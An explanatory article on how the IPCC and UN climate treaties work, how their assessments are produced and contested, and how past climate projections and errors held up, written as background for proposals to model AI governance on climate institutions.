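# Climate Science Assessment and Climate Governance as a Template for AI

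## What did the world build to deal with climate change, and why compare AI with it?

Climate governance consists of the bodies, treaties and yearly negotiations through which governments try to limit global warming. Its oldest international parts are a scientific panel, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), created in 1988, and a treaty, the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), adopted in 1992. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement of 2015 were both negotiated under that treaty. People who want international rules for artificial intelligence often propose copying one of these parts, and in 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI that commentators liken to the IPCC. Judging these efforts requires understanding the climate institutions they resemble and the problem governments meant those institutions to solve.

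### Stock and flow

Burning coal, oil and gas releases carbon dioxide (CO2), which traps heat. Yearly emissions add to the stock of CO2 already in the air, like water running from a tap into a bath. Plants, soils and oceans act as a drain, and absorbed 49% of human emissions over the past decade, according to *Global carbon budget* (2026), a summary by Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, of an international yearly count of the same name. Much of the rest stays in the air for centuries. The concentration of CO2 will reach about 427.7 parts per million in 2026, 54% above the pre-industrial level.

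Warming follows the total. To a good approximation, the temperature rise that CO2 causes is proportional to all the CO2 that humans have ever emitted:

warming ≈ k × cumulative emissions

The constant k is roughly 0.5 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2. This follows from a figure in the UN Environment Programme's (UNEP) yearly report, which compares countries' pledges with the cuts that their temperature goals require. According to the Mail & Guardian's account of the report, *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), five more years of CO2 emissions at current levels would add about 200 billion tonnes and raise peak warming by around 0.1 °C.

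Proportionality also makes it possible to define a carbon budget, the amount that humans can still emit before warming reaches a given level. CSIRO estimates the budget for an even chance of staying below 1.5 °C at 150 billion tonnes. Emissions in 2026 should be 43.3 billion tonnes, and at that rate the budget would last about three and a half years. The budget for 2 °C is 1,035 billion tonnes, which would last 24 years.

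If emissions hold steady, the temperature keeps rising, just as a bath keeps filling while the tap is half open. In 2020 the pandemic cut fossil emissions by 5.7%, the largest drop since at least 1960, but the concentration of CO2 still rose. The warming from CO2 stops only when net emissions fall to about zero. Lowering the temperature after that requires taking carbon out of the air. UNEP estimates that returning to 1.5 °C would mean removing about 320 billion tonnes over this century, and it doubts that removal on that scale is achievable.

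Old emissions count as well, since a tonne from 1950 has warmed the planet about as much as a tonne from last year will. Every negotiation therefore includes a dispute over past emissions. Vasilopoulos reported in *COP31 Ends Without Climate Agreement as Divisions Deepen Over Fossil Fuels* that, at the UN climate talks of November 2026, the Saudi negotiator argued that Arab nations had produced less than 2% of historical emissions and that rich industrial countries should carry the main responsibility.

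Methane breaks down in about a decade, so a steady flow of it adds far less to warming over time than a steady flow of CO2, which accumulates. CO2 is also emitted in larger amounts, which makes it the main problem. Fossil CO2 made up 74.5% of greenhouse gas emissions in 2024 and methane 17.9%, according to EDGAR's *2025 report* (2025), from the European Commission's emissions database.

### Public goods and free riding

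A stable climate fits economists' definition of a public good well: nobody can keep others from enjoying it, and one person's enjoyment leaves no less for the rest. CO2 mixes through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne does the same harm wherever it is emitted. A country that cuts its emissions pays the full cost but shares the benefit with everyone else.

Suppose that 100 equal countries share all climate damage equally, and that cutting one tonne of emissions costs $50 and prevents $200 of damage worldwide. A country that cuts a tonne on its own pays $50 and gets back $2. If all 100 countries cut a tonne, each pays $50 and gets back $200, a gain of $150. But a country would gain even more, $198, if the other 99 each cut a tonne and it paid nothing. Enjoying a benefit that others pay for is called free riding. In general, with *n* equal countries, a cut is worth making for the world when its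 benefit *b* exceeds its cost *c*, but worth making for one country alone only when *b*/*n* exceeds *c*.

Real countries are not equal, and the temptation to wait for others to cut emissions varies with their size. Germany produced 1.46% of the world's fossil CO2 in 2024, according to EDGAR. Had it stopped burning fossil fuels altogether, Germans would have paid the whole cost and global emissions would have fallen by 1.46%. China produced 33%, so its own cuts would do more to limit the warming it faces. The example also leaves out what a country gains at home from burning less coal, especially cleaner air, and these gains can be large enough to justify the cost. Still, the basic incentive is to wait, and no world government exists to forbid it, so countries have had to bargain.

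### The IPCC, the UNFCCC and the COP

Newspapers often run these names together. The IPCC assesses research, the UNFCCC is the treaty, and the COP is the treaty members' yearly meeting.

The World Meteorological Organization and UNEP set up the IPCC in 1988, and 195 governments now belong to it. Hundreds of scientists volunteer to review published studies for the panel, which does no original research. Every five to seven years they produce an assessment report, with one volume on the physical science, one on impacts and adaptation, one on cutting emissions, and a synthesis of all three. The sixth came out between 2021 and 2023, and the seventh is in preparation. Governments approve the wording of each report's summary, but the panel cannot tell them what to do. Ben Orlove, a lead author of one of the panel's special reports, described it as "policy-relevant but policy-neutral" in the Hindustan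 Times' *Ahead of COP31, an impasse over when the next big climate warning*.

The UNFCCC is a legal text. Its stated objective is to stabilise the concentration of greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent dangerous interference with the climate, which is a goal about the stock. It sets no emissions limit for any country. Kyoto and Paris, which tried to supply what it lacked, are separate treaties under the same roof, and a country can belong to the UNFCCC without belonging to either. (To add to the confusion, people also use "UNFCCC" for the secretariat in Bonn that services all three.)

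COP stands for Conference of the Parties, where a "party" is a member of a treaty. The first, COP1, met in Berlin in 1995. A COP mostly produces decisions, which delegates adopt by consensus and no parliament has to ratify. The most visible is the cover decision, a general political statement at the end of the meeting. COP31, which met in Antalya, Türkiye, in November 2026, failed to adopt one because governments could not agree on whether to mention fossil fuels, as the Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) reported. Calling the whole meeting a collapse would be misleading, though, because delegates agreed on 36 other agenda items, including guidance on carbon markets and rules for a work programme on finance, according to the Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*.

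The scientific and political processes are linked at fixed points. IPCC findings helped to bring the 1.5 °C aim into the Paris Agreement, and many governments want the seventh assessment finished in time for the next global stocktake. The stocktake is the five-yearly review of collective progress under Paris, and the next one is due to conclude in November 2028. Other governments object to tying the scientists' schedule to the diplomatic calendar. In October 2026 the IPCC's member governments met in Addis Ababa to settle the dates, but they failed to agree and suspended the session without settling the budget either.

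### Signing, ratifying and leaving

Joining a treaty takes several steps. Negotiators first adopt a text, which fixes the wording but doesn't bind any country. By signing it, a country declares that it intends to join and agrees not to undermine the treaty's purpose in the meantime. The treaty's obligations bind the country only once it ratifies, which means giving formal consent after any approval its constitution requires. The treaty itself must also enter into force, which usually happens when enough countries have ratified. The Paris Agreement needed at least 55 parties that together produced at least 55% of world emissions, and it entered into force less than a year after it was adopted. The Kyoto Protocol took more than seven years. The United States signed Kyoto in 1998 but never ratified it, so the US emissions target was never binding.

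Leaving is simpler. Under both the UNFCCC and the Paris Agreement, a party sends written notice to the UN, and its membership ends a year after the notice arrives. Neither treaty imposes a penalty for leaving. The United States left the Paris Agreement in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021, and, according to Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*, left again in January 2026.

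In that same month President Trump ordered the country out of 66 international organisations, including the UNFCCC and the IPCC. The UNFCCC is a treaty with a notice period, so US membership could not lapse before January 2027. The IPCC is a panel with no treaty of its own to leave, so a government can simply stop attending and paying. The loss of US money is significant for such a small body, because the United States had been its biggest funder, giving an average of $1.7 million a year under President Biden, according to the Hindustan Times.

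### Timeline

- **1988:** The World Meteorological Organization and UNEP found the IPCC.
- **1992:** Governments adopt the UNFCCC and open it for signature at the Rio Earth Summit.
- **1997:** COP3 adopts the Kyoto Protocol, with binding targets for industrialised countries.
- **2005:** Kyoto enters into force without the United States.
- **2009:** COP15 in Copenhagen fails to produce the successor treaty that many had expected.
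- **2015:** COP21 adopts the Paris Agreement, under which every country sets its own target.
- **2023:** The first global stocktake ends at COP28 in Dubai with a call to move away from fossil fuels.
- **July 2025:** The International Court of Justice gives an advisory opinion on states' climate obligations.
- **January 2026:** The United States leaves the Paris Agreement for the second time.
- **November 2026:** COP31 closes in Antalya without an overall agreement.

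### Emissions and warming so far

Parties to the UNFCCC usually use 1990 as their baseline. EDGAR's figures for CO2 from fossil fuels and industry are below, in billions of tonnes.

| | 1990 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 22.66 | 39.63 | +75% |
| China | 2.41 | 13.12 | +444% |
| United States | 4.98 | 4.63 | −7% |
| India | 0.60 | 3.15 | +425% |
| European Union (27) | 3.81 | 2.46 | −35% |

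China alone accounts for more than three-fifths of the world's increase. The Global Carbon Budget, which uses a somewhat different method and gives a lower total, projects 38.2 billion tonnes for 2026, 0.4% less than the year before. The uncertainty range runs from a 1.5% fall to a 0.6% rise, so it is too early to call this a turning point.

According to Down To Earth's *Emissions Gap Report 2026* (2026), UNEP estimates that global greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 had the same warming effect as 58.4 billion tonnes of CO2, give or take 5.5 billion. That is 0.1 billion tonnes less than in 2024.

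The world has warmed by roughly 1.4 °C since pre-industrial times, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026). Single months and years can be hotter than that because of the weather, and especially El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific. The year 2024 was the first calendar year above 1.5 °C, and September 2026 reached 1.63 °C. Scientists judge the Paris goal on averages over decades, and by that measure the world has not yet passed 1.5 °C, though UNEP now calls passing it unavoidable. UNEP projects warming this century of 2.8 °C under current policies, 2.6 °C if countries fully carry out their pledges, and about 2.1 °C if they also meet their additional net-zero targets.

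We can't conclude that the institutions achieved nothing, because nobody can observe the same decades without them. Total CO2 emissions grew by 0.3% a year over the past decade, down from 1.7% in the decade before, and CSIRO lists 40 economies that cut their fossil emissions significantly while they grew. It is much harder to tell how much of this the treaties caused and how much came from cheaper technology or slower growth.

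### Why people compare AI with climate change

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, build them, and the same model can write software, answer medical questions or help plan a cyberattack. People who worry about such models look to climate because the two problems seem similar. The effects are global, since a model released in one country can do damage in any other. Experts are warning of harms much larger than any that have yet occurred, as climate scientists did in the 1980s. And no country can solve the problem alone. The free-riding problem is broadly the same as in climate, because a country that holds its own developers back loses business, while any resulting safety benefits everybody, including the rivals who carried on.

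Climate is only one of the comparisons people draw with AI, and not the leading one. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, lists it beside the invention of fire and first contact with aliens, and finds that nuclear models dominate proposals about catastrophic risk. She reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics often dismiss such work because the two technologies differ so much. Hatz grants most of the differences but argues that much of an analogy's use does not depend on close likeness. An analogy can supply concepts for describing a strategic situation and make ambitious proposals discussable. Researchers can also learn from finding that a policy which worked for nuclear weapons would fail for AI. She makes this argument only for nuclear weapons, but it also suits climate, where there are many failures to learn from and where AI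 differs in its speed, among other things.

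## How does the IPCC produce a report that governments accept?

Before the IPCC existed, a small panel of independent scientists called the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases advised on climate. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), UNEP and an international council of scientific unions formed it in 1986, a year after scientists meeting in Villach, Austria, warned of warming greater than any in human history and urged governments to consider a treaty. The Villach warning split the US government. Shardul Agrawala's *Context and Early Origins of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (1998) found that the State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency favoured international action, while the Department of Energy distrusted conclusions that no government's experts had examined. An intergovernmental panel suited both sides because it would give officials who feared a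 rush to a treaty a say in what the scientists reported, while providing those who wanted a treaty with findings that other governments could not easily disown.

The IPCC first met in November 1988. A month later, the UN General Assembly endorsed it and gave it a mandate to assess the size, timing and effects of climate change and "realistic response strategies", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the panel's current troubles. What to do about warming is a political question, so the panel's work has involved politics from the start.

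### Who does the work

Delegates of the member governments meet about twice a year in the plenary, which chooses the reports, approves the budget and elects the leadership. The plenary decides by consensus, so a proposal fails if even a few governments keep objecting. The leadership is a bureau of 34 climate experts from all regions, who serve for one assessment cycle. Jim Skea, a British energy researcher, has chaired it since 2023.

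A separate working group produces each of an assessment's three volumes. Working Group I covers the physical science, II covers impacts and III covers mitigation, which means cutting emissions. Two co-chairs run each group with the help of a small technical staff, which a host country usually pays for. Most of the volunteer authors are researchers whose universities or institutes still pay their salaries. This keeps the IPCC's costs low but favours people whose employers can spare them.

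### One report from start to finish

The Working Group I volume of the sixth assessment (AR6) took a little over four years. In May 2017, experts drafted a list of chapters at a scoping meeting in Addis Ababa. Governments approved this outline in plenary that September, so they settled which questions the report would cover before the writing began.

Governments and observer organisations then nominated authors, and the working group's bureau chose among them for expertise, while also seeking a balance of regions, sexes, and new and experienced authors. By the IPCC's count, it appointed 234 people: 31 coordinating lead authors, 167 lead authors and 36 review editors. Another 517 contributing authors supplied passages or data on particular points. Together they cited more than 14,000 papers. They could use only work that journals had accepted by the end of January 2021, six months before the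 report came out.

The draft went through three rounds of review:

- **First draft, experts only:** 750 reviewers sent 23,462 comments. Anyone who declares relevant expertise can take part.
- **Second draft, experts and governments:** 1,279 experts and a number of governments sent 51,387 comments.
- **Final draft, governments only:** 47 governments sent 3,158 comments, mainly on the summary.

The authors had to answer all 78,007 comments in writing, and the IPCC publishes the answers. Review editors check that every comment has been answered, a duty the panel strengthened after an error about Himalayan glaciers came to light in 2010.

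Governments then *accept* the chapters as a whole, without editing them, and *approve* the Summary for Policymakers line by line. A co-chair puts a sentence on the screen, delegates object or propose changes, and the sentence stays there until nobody objects. If the plenary can't agree, the chair sends a few delegates and authors to a side room to work out a compromise. Authors can refuse any wording that the chapters don't support, so delegates have little power to insert a falsehood, but they can soften, move or block a sentence. The AR6 volume went through this process online over two weeks in the summer of 2021.

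Governments bargained over wording when they approved the synthesis report in March 2023, for example. Quartz reported that Saudi Arabia resisted a Finnish proposal to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, and that China tried to remove a sentence on how fast emissions must fall to hold warming to 1.5 °C. China did not object to the same numbers in a chart. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023) recorded that more than 650 people from 135 countries had registered for the session, which ran two days over.

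### Words for uncertainty

Hundreds of authors need to mean the same thing by "probably", so the IPCC fixes its vocabulary. It uses two scales.

*Confidence* expresses how far the authors trust a finding. They grade the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement among studies as low, medium or high. They then use both grades to judge their confidence on five levels, from very low to very high. For example, they have high or very high confidence in a finding when robust evidence consistently supports it, and low confidence when it rests on a few studies that contradict each other.

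*Likelihood* expresses a probability. Authors use it when they can put numbers on the uncertainty. The main terms are:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

AR6 uses both scales in its estimate of climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow if the concentration of CO2 doubled and stayed there. It draws on four lines of evidence: the physics of feedbacks such as clouds, temperature records since the nineteenth century, the climates of the distant past, and comparisons between models and observations. Its best estimate is 3 °C, with a *likely* range of 2.5 to 4 °C (at least a 66% chance that the true value lies inside it) and a *very likely* range of 2 to 5 °C (at least a 90% chance).

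They then graded their confidence in the limits of those ranges. It was high for three of them (2, 2.5 and 4 °C) but only medium for the 5 °C limit, because the evidence could not rule out higher values. This difference matters to a city planning its sea defences, because the chance of a sensitivity above 5 °C is small, but how small is less certain than the rest of the estimate.

The IPCC's terms for probability work less well for readers who don't know how they are defined. In a 2009 experiment, the psychologist David Budescu and two colleagues gave volunteers sentences from IPCC reports, and many of them took "very likely" to mean a probability well below 90%. Printing the numbers beside the words helped.

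### What approval buys and what it costs

David Guston called bodies of this kind "boundary organisations" in *Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (2001). They sit between science and politics, involve people from both, and answer to both. In the IPCC, scientists can object if the text departs from the literature and governments can object if it is not useful to them, so the panel fails if it loses the support of either group.

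David Cash and colleagues argued in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003) that scientific advice influences decisions when its users find it salient (it answers questions they face, in time to matter), credible (the science is sound) and legitimate (the process treated everyone fairly). Efforts to improve one quality often damage another. For example, bringing more governments into the drafting may make a report more legitimate to governments but less credible to scientists.

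Government approval mainly gives the IPCC's reports legitimacy. Once governments have approved a summary, they all recognise its findings as facts, according to the German news agency dpa in Rhein-Zeitung's *Klimawandel* (2026). A delegate at a COP who disputes a sentence in the summary is therefore disputing something her own government agreed to, which would not be the case if a panel of independent experts had issued the summary alone.

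In April 2014, governments meeting in Berlin removed important figures from the Working Group III summary of the fifth assessment before approving it. The draft figures sorted countries by the World Bank's income groups and showed that upper-middle-income countries, above all China, had produced most of the recent growth in emissions. Several developing countries objected. The 1992 climate treaty had divided the world into industrialised countries and the rest, and negotiators of what became the Paris Agreement were about to decide whether to keep that division. A chart by income group, approved by every government, would have been a strong argument against keeping it. The approved summary still showed emissions by gas and economic sector, but not by country group.

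Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had led the chapter on international cooperation, complained in an open letter that his section of the summary had lost almost three-quarters of its text. Any sentence that made one government uncomfortable had to be removed. He suggested "Summary by Policymakers" as a better title.

Some of his fellow authors were more forgiving. Navroz Dubash and two colleagues argued in *Political implications of data presentation* (2014) that the way a report groups countries has political consequences, so governments were bound to contest it. That seems right, since a chart of yearly emissions by income group draws attention to China, while a chart of all emissions since 1850 draws it to the United States and Europe. But the summary could have included both charts, and deleting the data left its readers with neither. The figures stayed in the chapters and the longer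 technical summary, which governments do not edit line by line and which far fewer people read. Anyone designing an IPCC for AI also has to decide whether to require government approval. A panel that didn't need it could have kept the figures in the summary, but no government would have endorsed them.

### The deadlock over the seventh assessment

Governments can also use their veto before there is any text. In earlier cycles they agreed on a timetable for the reports within two years of starting, and in the first cycle they did so in seven months. The seventh cycle (AR7) began in July 2023, but sessions in Istanbul, Sofia, Hangzhou, Lima, Bangkok and Addis Ababa all ended without a timetable for the three working-group reports.

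One camp wants all three out before the global stocktake of November 2028, and the other wants the impacts and mitigation reports to come later. In Addis Ababa, in October 2026, delegates reduced seven proposals to four, which Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, listed with these approval dates:

| | Physical science | Impacts | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
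| Option 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| Option 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| Option 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| Option 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

The governments that want the assessment by 2028 are appealing to what Cash and colleagues call salience. An assessment is of little use if it arrives after the decision it was meant to inform, and the next stocktake would not come until 2033. This matters most to small countries. According to the *Summary report, 27–30 October 2025* (2025) by Earth Negotiations Bulletin, whose reporters attend the closed sessions, Australia pointed out in Lima that the reports let countries with few climate scientists take part in international meetings. Sweden added that a longer cycle means more papers to read, and one of the co-chairs feared that unpaid authors would gradually drop out.

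The other side argues from legitimacy. Kenya called a realistic timetable "a great equalizer". Researchers in poorer countries need longer to get their work into journals before the cut-off date, and a ministry with one or two climate officials cannot review several enormous drafts back to back. India also maintained that the stocktake is extraneous to the IPCC and that no rule obliges the panel to meet its deadline. Russia said that aligning the two would send a negative signal. (The panel's rules do tell it to coordinate its sessions with related international meetings "to the extent possible", as Skea reminded them.)

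Supporters of the faster timetable say it is no more rushed than the fifth or sixth assessment, but the dates that Carbon Brief compiled only partly support this. Under Option 1, the last of the three reports would arrive five years and two months after the cycle began. The fifth assessment took six years to reach that point and the sixth took six and a half, although a pandemic and three special reports slowed the sixth. The fourth took just over five years. Option 3, the slowest on the list, would take six years, the same as the fifth. Both timetables are therefore close to those of past assessments.

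The 2028 camp also tends to overstate the benefits of a faster schedule. The stocktake's technical phase, in which experts review the evidence, ends in June 2028, and under every option only the physical science report would be ready by then. Matti Goldberg, a former member of the UNFCCC secretariat, told Carbon Brief that even the fast schedule was "already kind of late". The impacts and mitigation reports would be ready only for the final, political phase, though approved findings put the most pressure on governments in that phase.

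Many observers doubt that capacity is the real objection. Saudi Arabia, India, Russia, Iran, Iraq, Algeria, Syria and Belarus favoured 2029 for the impacts and mitigation reports, according to Down To Earth's *IPCC fails to agree on climate science report timeline for sixth time* (2026), and several of them depend on oil and gas. The group of Least Developed Countries, whose ministries are among the smallest in the world, wants the reports in 2028 and called delay a betrayal. Lindsey Fielder-Cook, who observed the Lima talks for the Quakers, told Carbon Brief in *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is ‘unprecedented’ in IPCC history* (2025) that she suspected complaints about timing hid objections the countries would not state publicly. She also thought the same governments had genuine grievances, for example over how climate models treat fairness between rich and poor countries. Both are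 probably true, which makes the dispute hard to settle, because a concession on capacity won't satisfy a government that wants the delay itself.

The quarrel itself has made the panel less inclusive. The Hangzhou session in early 2025 overran by more than 30 hours, and many delegates from small islands and the poorest countries had to leave before the final decisions, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after ‘most difficult’ meeting in China*. Delegates now struggle even to approve the minutes. In Lima, Saudi Arabia rejected the record of an earlier session because it used phrases that showed how widely members had supported a view.

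The IPCC has also become short of money. The United States provided 30% of all the direct contributions the panel has ever received, but it stopped paying well before it left and gave nothing in the first half of 2025. In those six months the IPCC received 1.2 million Swiss francs in total and spent 2.9 million. It had started the year with 17.8 million in reserve, so it was not about to run out, but the shortage makes a compromise harder to reach. In Addis Ababa, delegates discussed paying for two representatives from each developing country instead of one, which would have met part of Kenya's complaint. The secretariat estimated that this could raise the cost of finishing AR7 by up to a quarter, according to UA.News' *IPCC scientists continue AR7 work despite deadlock*, and the idea lapsed when the session ended without a budget.

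That left the panel with no approved spending for 2027. Governments met again online from 1 December 2026, and in the early hours of 4 December they agreed on a budget of about 10 million francs. Boursorama's *Climat : un budget pour le Giec mais toujours pas d'accord* cites a French diplomatic source, who told the news agency AFP that Saudi Arabia, India and Russia had pushed for a partial budget that would have restricted the panel's work, but gave up after China sided with the majority. The source represents one party to the dispute. If the account is accurate, China's move is significant, because in Lima it had wanted the cycle to run into late 2029.

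The governments put off the timetable to their next session, in Singapore in March 2027. The IPCC announced that it could continue work on all its planned reports. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that Robert Vautard, the French co-chair of Working Group I, called the announcement "optimistic" and even "misleading". He said the panel could go on, but under very difficult conditions. UA.News' *Grupa klimatyczna ONZ odroczyła finansowanie kluczowych spotkań* (2026) reports that governments had also postponed funding for some of the meetings at which authors are supposed to prepare the main reports.

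The lack of a timetable has so far done little harm to the writing, because the rival schedules had the same meetings in the early years. Skea had warned that the dates of author meetings and reviews would start to differ during 2027. From then on, each postponement makes the 2028 date harder to meet, and the governments that prefer 2029 can get their way by continuing to disagree.

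## Have the IPCC's findings held up, and how did it survive its errors?

The governments arguing over the IPCC's seventh assessment all assume its findings will be valuable. Scientists had been projecting future warming for 20 years before the IPCC first did so in 1990, so there are now decades of projections to compare with measured temperatures.

### Projections against observations

Hausfather, Drake and colleagues tested 17 projections of global temperature in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020). Fourteen came from papers published between 1970 and 1993, and three from the IPCC's first three assessments. They compared each projected rate of warming with the observed rate, from the year of publication until 2017 or the end of the projection. Ten matched the observed rate to within the 95% margin of error. Four projected too much warming and three too little.

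But a climate model does not predict emissions. Modellers make assumptions about future greenhouse gases, and the model calculates the warming that would follow. The link between the two is *radiative forcing*, the change in the planet's energy balance, in watts per square metre (W/m²). A projection can therefore go wrong because the model's physics is wrong or because people emitted more or less than the modellers assumed. To separate the two, Hausfather and colleagues calculated how much warming went with each unit of forcing:

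implied response = 3.7 × change in temperature ÷ change in forcing

Doubling the concentration of CO2 adds about 3.7 W/m² of forcing, so multiplying the warming per W/m² by 3.7 gives the warming per doubling. Suppose a model projected 0.25 °C of warming over a decade from a 0.5 W/m² rise in forcing, but forcing rose by only 0.4 W/m² and the world warmed by 0.2 °C. The model overstated the warming by a quarter, but both pairs of figures imply 1.85 °C per doubling, so its physics was right. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections matched observations.

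The best-known example is the set of three scenarios that James Hansen of NASA presented to the US Senate in 1988. He called the middle one, B, the most plausible, but it overstated later warming by around 54%. Forcing in scenario B grew 27% faster than it did in reality, mainly because Hansen assumed more methane and halocarbons, a family of gases that includes the refrigerants governments phased out by treaty to protect the ozone layer. A physicist can't be expected to foresee the treaty's success. Per unit of forcing, the model still warmed about a fifth too much (1.54 ÷ 1.27 ≈ 1.21), which is within the uncertainty of the observations. The IPCC's 1990 projection also overstated warming, and it assumed that forcing would grow 55% faster than it did, but its warming per unit of forcing agreed with observations.

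The correction also identifies models that were right by luck. A 1970 projection by the meteorologist J. Murray Mitchell matched observed temperatures closely because two errors cancelled out, but it failed the corrected test. Like several others of its time, it ignored the delay while the oceans absorb heat, which made its response too strong, and left out every gas except CO2, which made its forcing too weak.

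This result has limits. Five of the 17 projections came from Hansen's group at NASA, where one of the study's authors works, and the test covers only the global average temperature. A government planning for 2050 also needs the emissions assumptions to be right. Still, the basic physics was good enough by the late 1970s for Exxon's scientists to make accurate projections in private.

### Hot models and faster warming

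The newest models available for AR6 did worse in one respect. Modelling centres run the same experiments so that scientists can compare the results. In the sixth round, CMIP6, 18% of the models had a climate sensitivity above 5 °C. Many of these "hot models" reproduced past temperatures poorly, and those that scientists tested on the last ice age simulated it poorly too.

The IPCC had previously treated each model as equally good and averaged them, a practice known as "model democracy", but it abandoned this in AR6. Instead, it averaged the results of three studies that weighted models by how well they matched observed warming, then combined that average with a simpler model tuned to the best estimate of climate sensitivity. According to Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle 'hot models'* (2022), the resulting projections for 2100 were 0.2 to 0.7 °C lower than the plain average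 of the models.

The IPCC's fix covered global temperature and sea level but not, for example, local rainfall or heatwaves. Researchers who studied those often kept averaging all the models, so the studies the IPCC would assess next still contained the error it had corrected in its own headline numbers. *Climate simulations* (Hausfather, Marvel and colleagues, 2022) warned that findings of climate change being "worse than we thought" often came from the hot models.

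Record heat in 2023 and 2024 raised the opposite worry, that warming had sped up. Claudie Beaulieu and colleagues tested data up to 2023 and could not detect a recent acceleration. Grant Foster and Stefan Rahmstorf (2026) removed the estimated effects of El Niño, volcanoes and the sun, then found a significant acceleration, with the rate changing around 2013 or 2014. *The kinematics of global warming* (2026) supports their main conclusion with a different statistical method. In *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends*, Vera-Valdés (2026) controlled for El Niño and the sun and also found acceleration between 1970 and 2025 in all five major temperature datasets. But he showed that tests for a sudden break cannot reliably date a gradual change.

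The evidence now favours the view that warming has accelerated, though by how much and why are less clear. One likely cause is cleaner air. Sulphur particles from burning coal and ship fuel reflect sunlight, so removing them exposes warming that they had masked. Climate models include this effect, so faster warming would contradict the IPCC only if the rate moved outside the projected range.

### The glaciers that would vanish by 2035

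In 2007 the Working Group II volume of the fourth assessment (AR4) stated that the likelihood of Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 was "very high" if warming continued at its current rate. Bidisha Banerjee and George Collins traced the claim for Yale Climate Connections (2010):

- **1996:** The Russian glaciologist V. M. Kotlyakov published an estimate that the world's glaciers outside the polar regions would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2350.
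- **1999:** The Indian magazine *Down To Earth* printed the same areas with the year 2035, in an article on the Himalayas. It also attributed a forecast that the glaciers would vanish by 2035 to an unpublished report by the glaciologist Syed Hasnain, which contains no such forecast. *New Scientist* published the date too, after interviewing Hasnain, who later denied giving it.
- **2005:** The environmental group WWF repeated the date, citing *New Scientist*.
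- **2007:** The IPCC printed it, citing WWF.

Banerjee and Collins think the IPCC's authors copied the magazine *Down To Earth* rather than the WWF report they cited. One glacier had retreated 2,840 metres in 121 years, or about 23 metres a year. *Down To Earth* divided by 21 instead of 121 and got 135 metres a year. The IPCC's table contains the same mistake, while WWF's has the correct figure. RealClimate (2010), a blog run by climate scientists, found that the WWF citation was missing from both earlier drafts, so someone seems to have added it late to fill a gap.

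Reviewers had several chances to stop the error. The paragraph predicted that the glaciers would vanish and, in the next sentence, that 100,000 square kilometres would remain, about three times the area Himalayan glaciers cover today. The reviewer David Saltz pointed out the contradiction. The authors replied that they had "missed to clarify this one" and left the contradiction in. When Japan's government questioned the probability, the authors added the word "likely" to the second sentence. Georg Kaser, a glaciologist who was writing for Working Group I, says he warned the IPCC in 2006.

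The Canadian geographer Graham Cogley found the error in November 2009 by looking up the sources, according to MIT Technology Review's *Climate change authority admits mistake* (2010). At about the same time, the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, dismissed an Indian government paper that doubted rapid glacier loss as "voodoo science", which made the IPCC's later admission of the error more embarrassing. On 20 January 2010 the IPCC (2010) disowned the estimate and expressed regret that its authors had not followed its procedures. It stood by its broader conclusion that shrinking glaciers would reduce water supplies. The date did not appear in the Summary for Policymakers, so governments had not approved it line by line.

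### The stolen emails

The glacier story did more damage because the panel was already under attack over hacked emails, as Hood (2010) reported for the news agency AFP. In November 2009, shortly before the Copenhagen conference, someone published more than 1,000 emails taken from the Climatic Research Unit (CRU) at the University of East Anglia. The unit compiles one of the main records of global temperature, and several of its scientists had written for the IPCC.

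In the most quoted email, from 1999, the unit's director, Phil Jones, described using a "trick" to "hide the decline". The decline was in certain tree-ring data, which follow measured temperatures until about 1960 and then wrongly show cooling. In a graph for the cover of a WMO publication, Jones had replaced the later tree-ring data with thermometer readings without marking the join. In another email he promised to keep two papers out of the IPCC's next report, but the report cited both. He also asked a colleague to delete emails about the assessment after an outsider requested such correspondence under freedom of information law.

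Several bodies investigated:

- **The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee** (March 2010) found no reason to doubt Jones's scientific reputation, but criticised climate scientists' reluctance to share data and the university's handling of information requests.
- **Lord Oxburgh's panel** (April 2010) read 11 of the unit's papers and found no deliberate malpractice. It was surprised that the unit had not worked more closely with statisticians.
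- **Sir Muir Russell's review** (July 2010) did not doubt the scientists' honesty and found nothing that undermined the IPCC's conclusions. It judged the 1999 graph misleading and found a consistent failure to be open. Its team also built a temperature record from public data within two days and got much the same result as CRU.
- **Pennsylvania State University** (2010) cleared Michael Mann, an American scientist in the correspondence, of research misconduct.
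- **The UK Information Commissioner's Office** found that the university had breached its duties on information requests. It was too late to prosecute anyone.

Critics reasonably objected that the university had commissioned both the Oxburgh and Russell inquiries. The temperature record itself has had a more independent check. Richard Muller, a physicist who distrusted the existing records, led a team that built a new one, Berkeley Earth, which in 2011 showed about the same warming.

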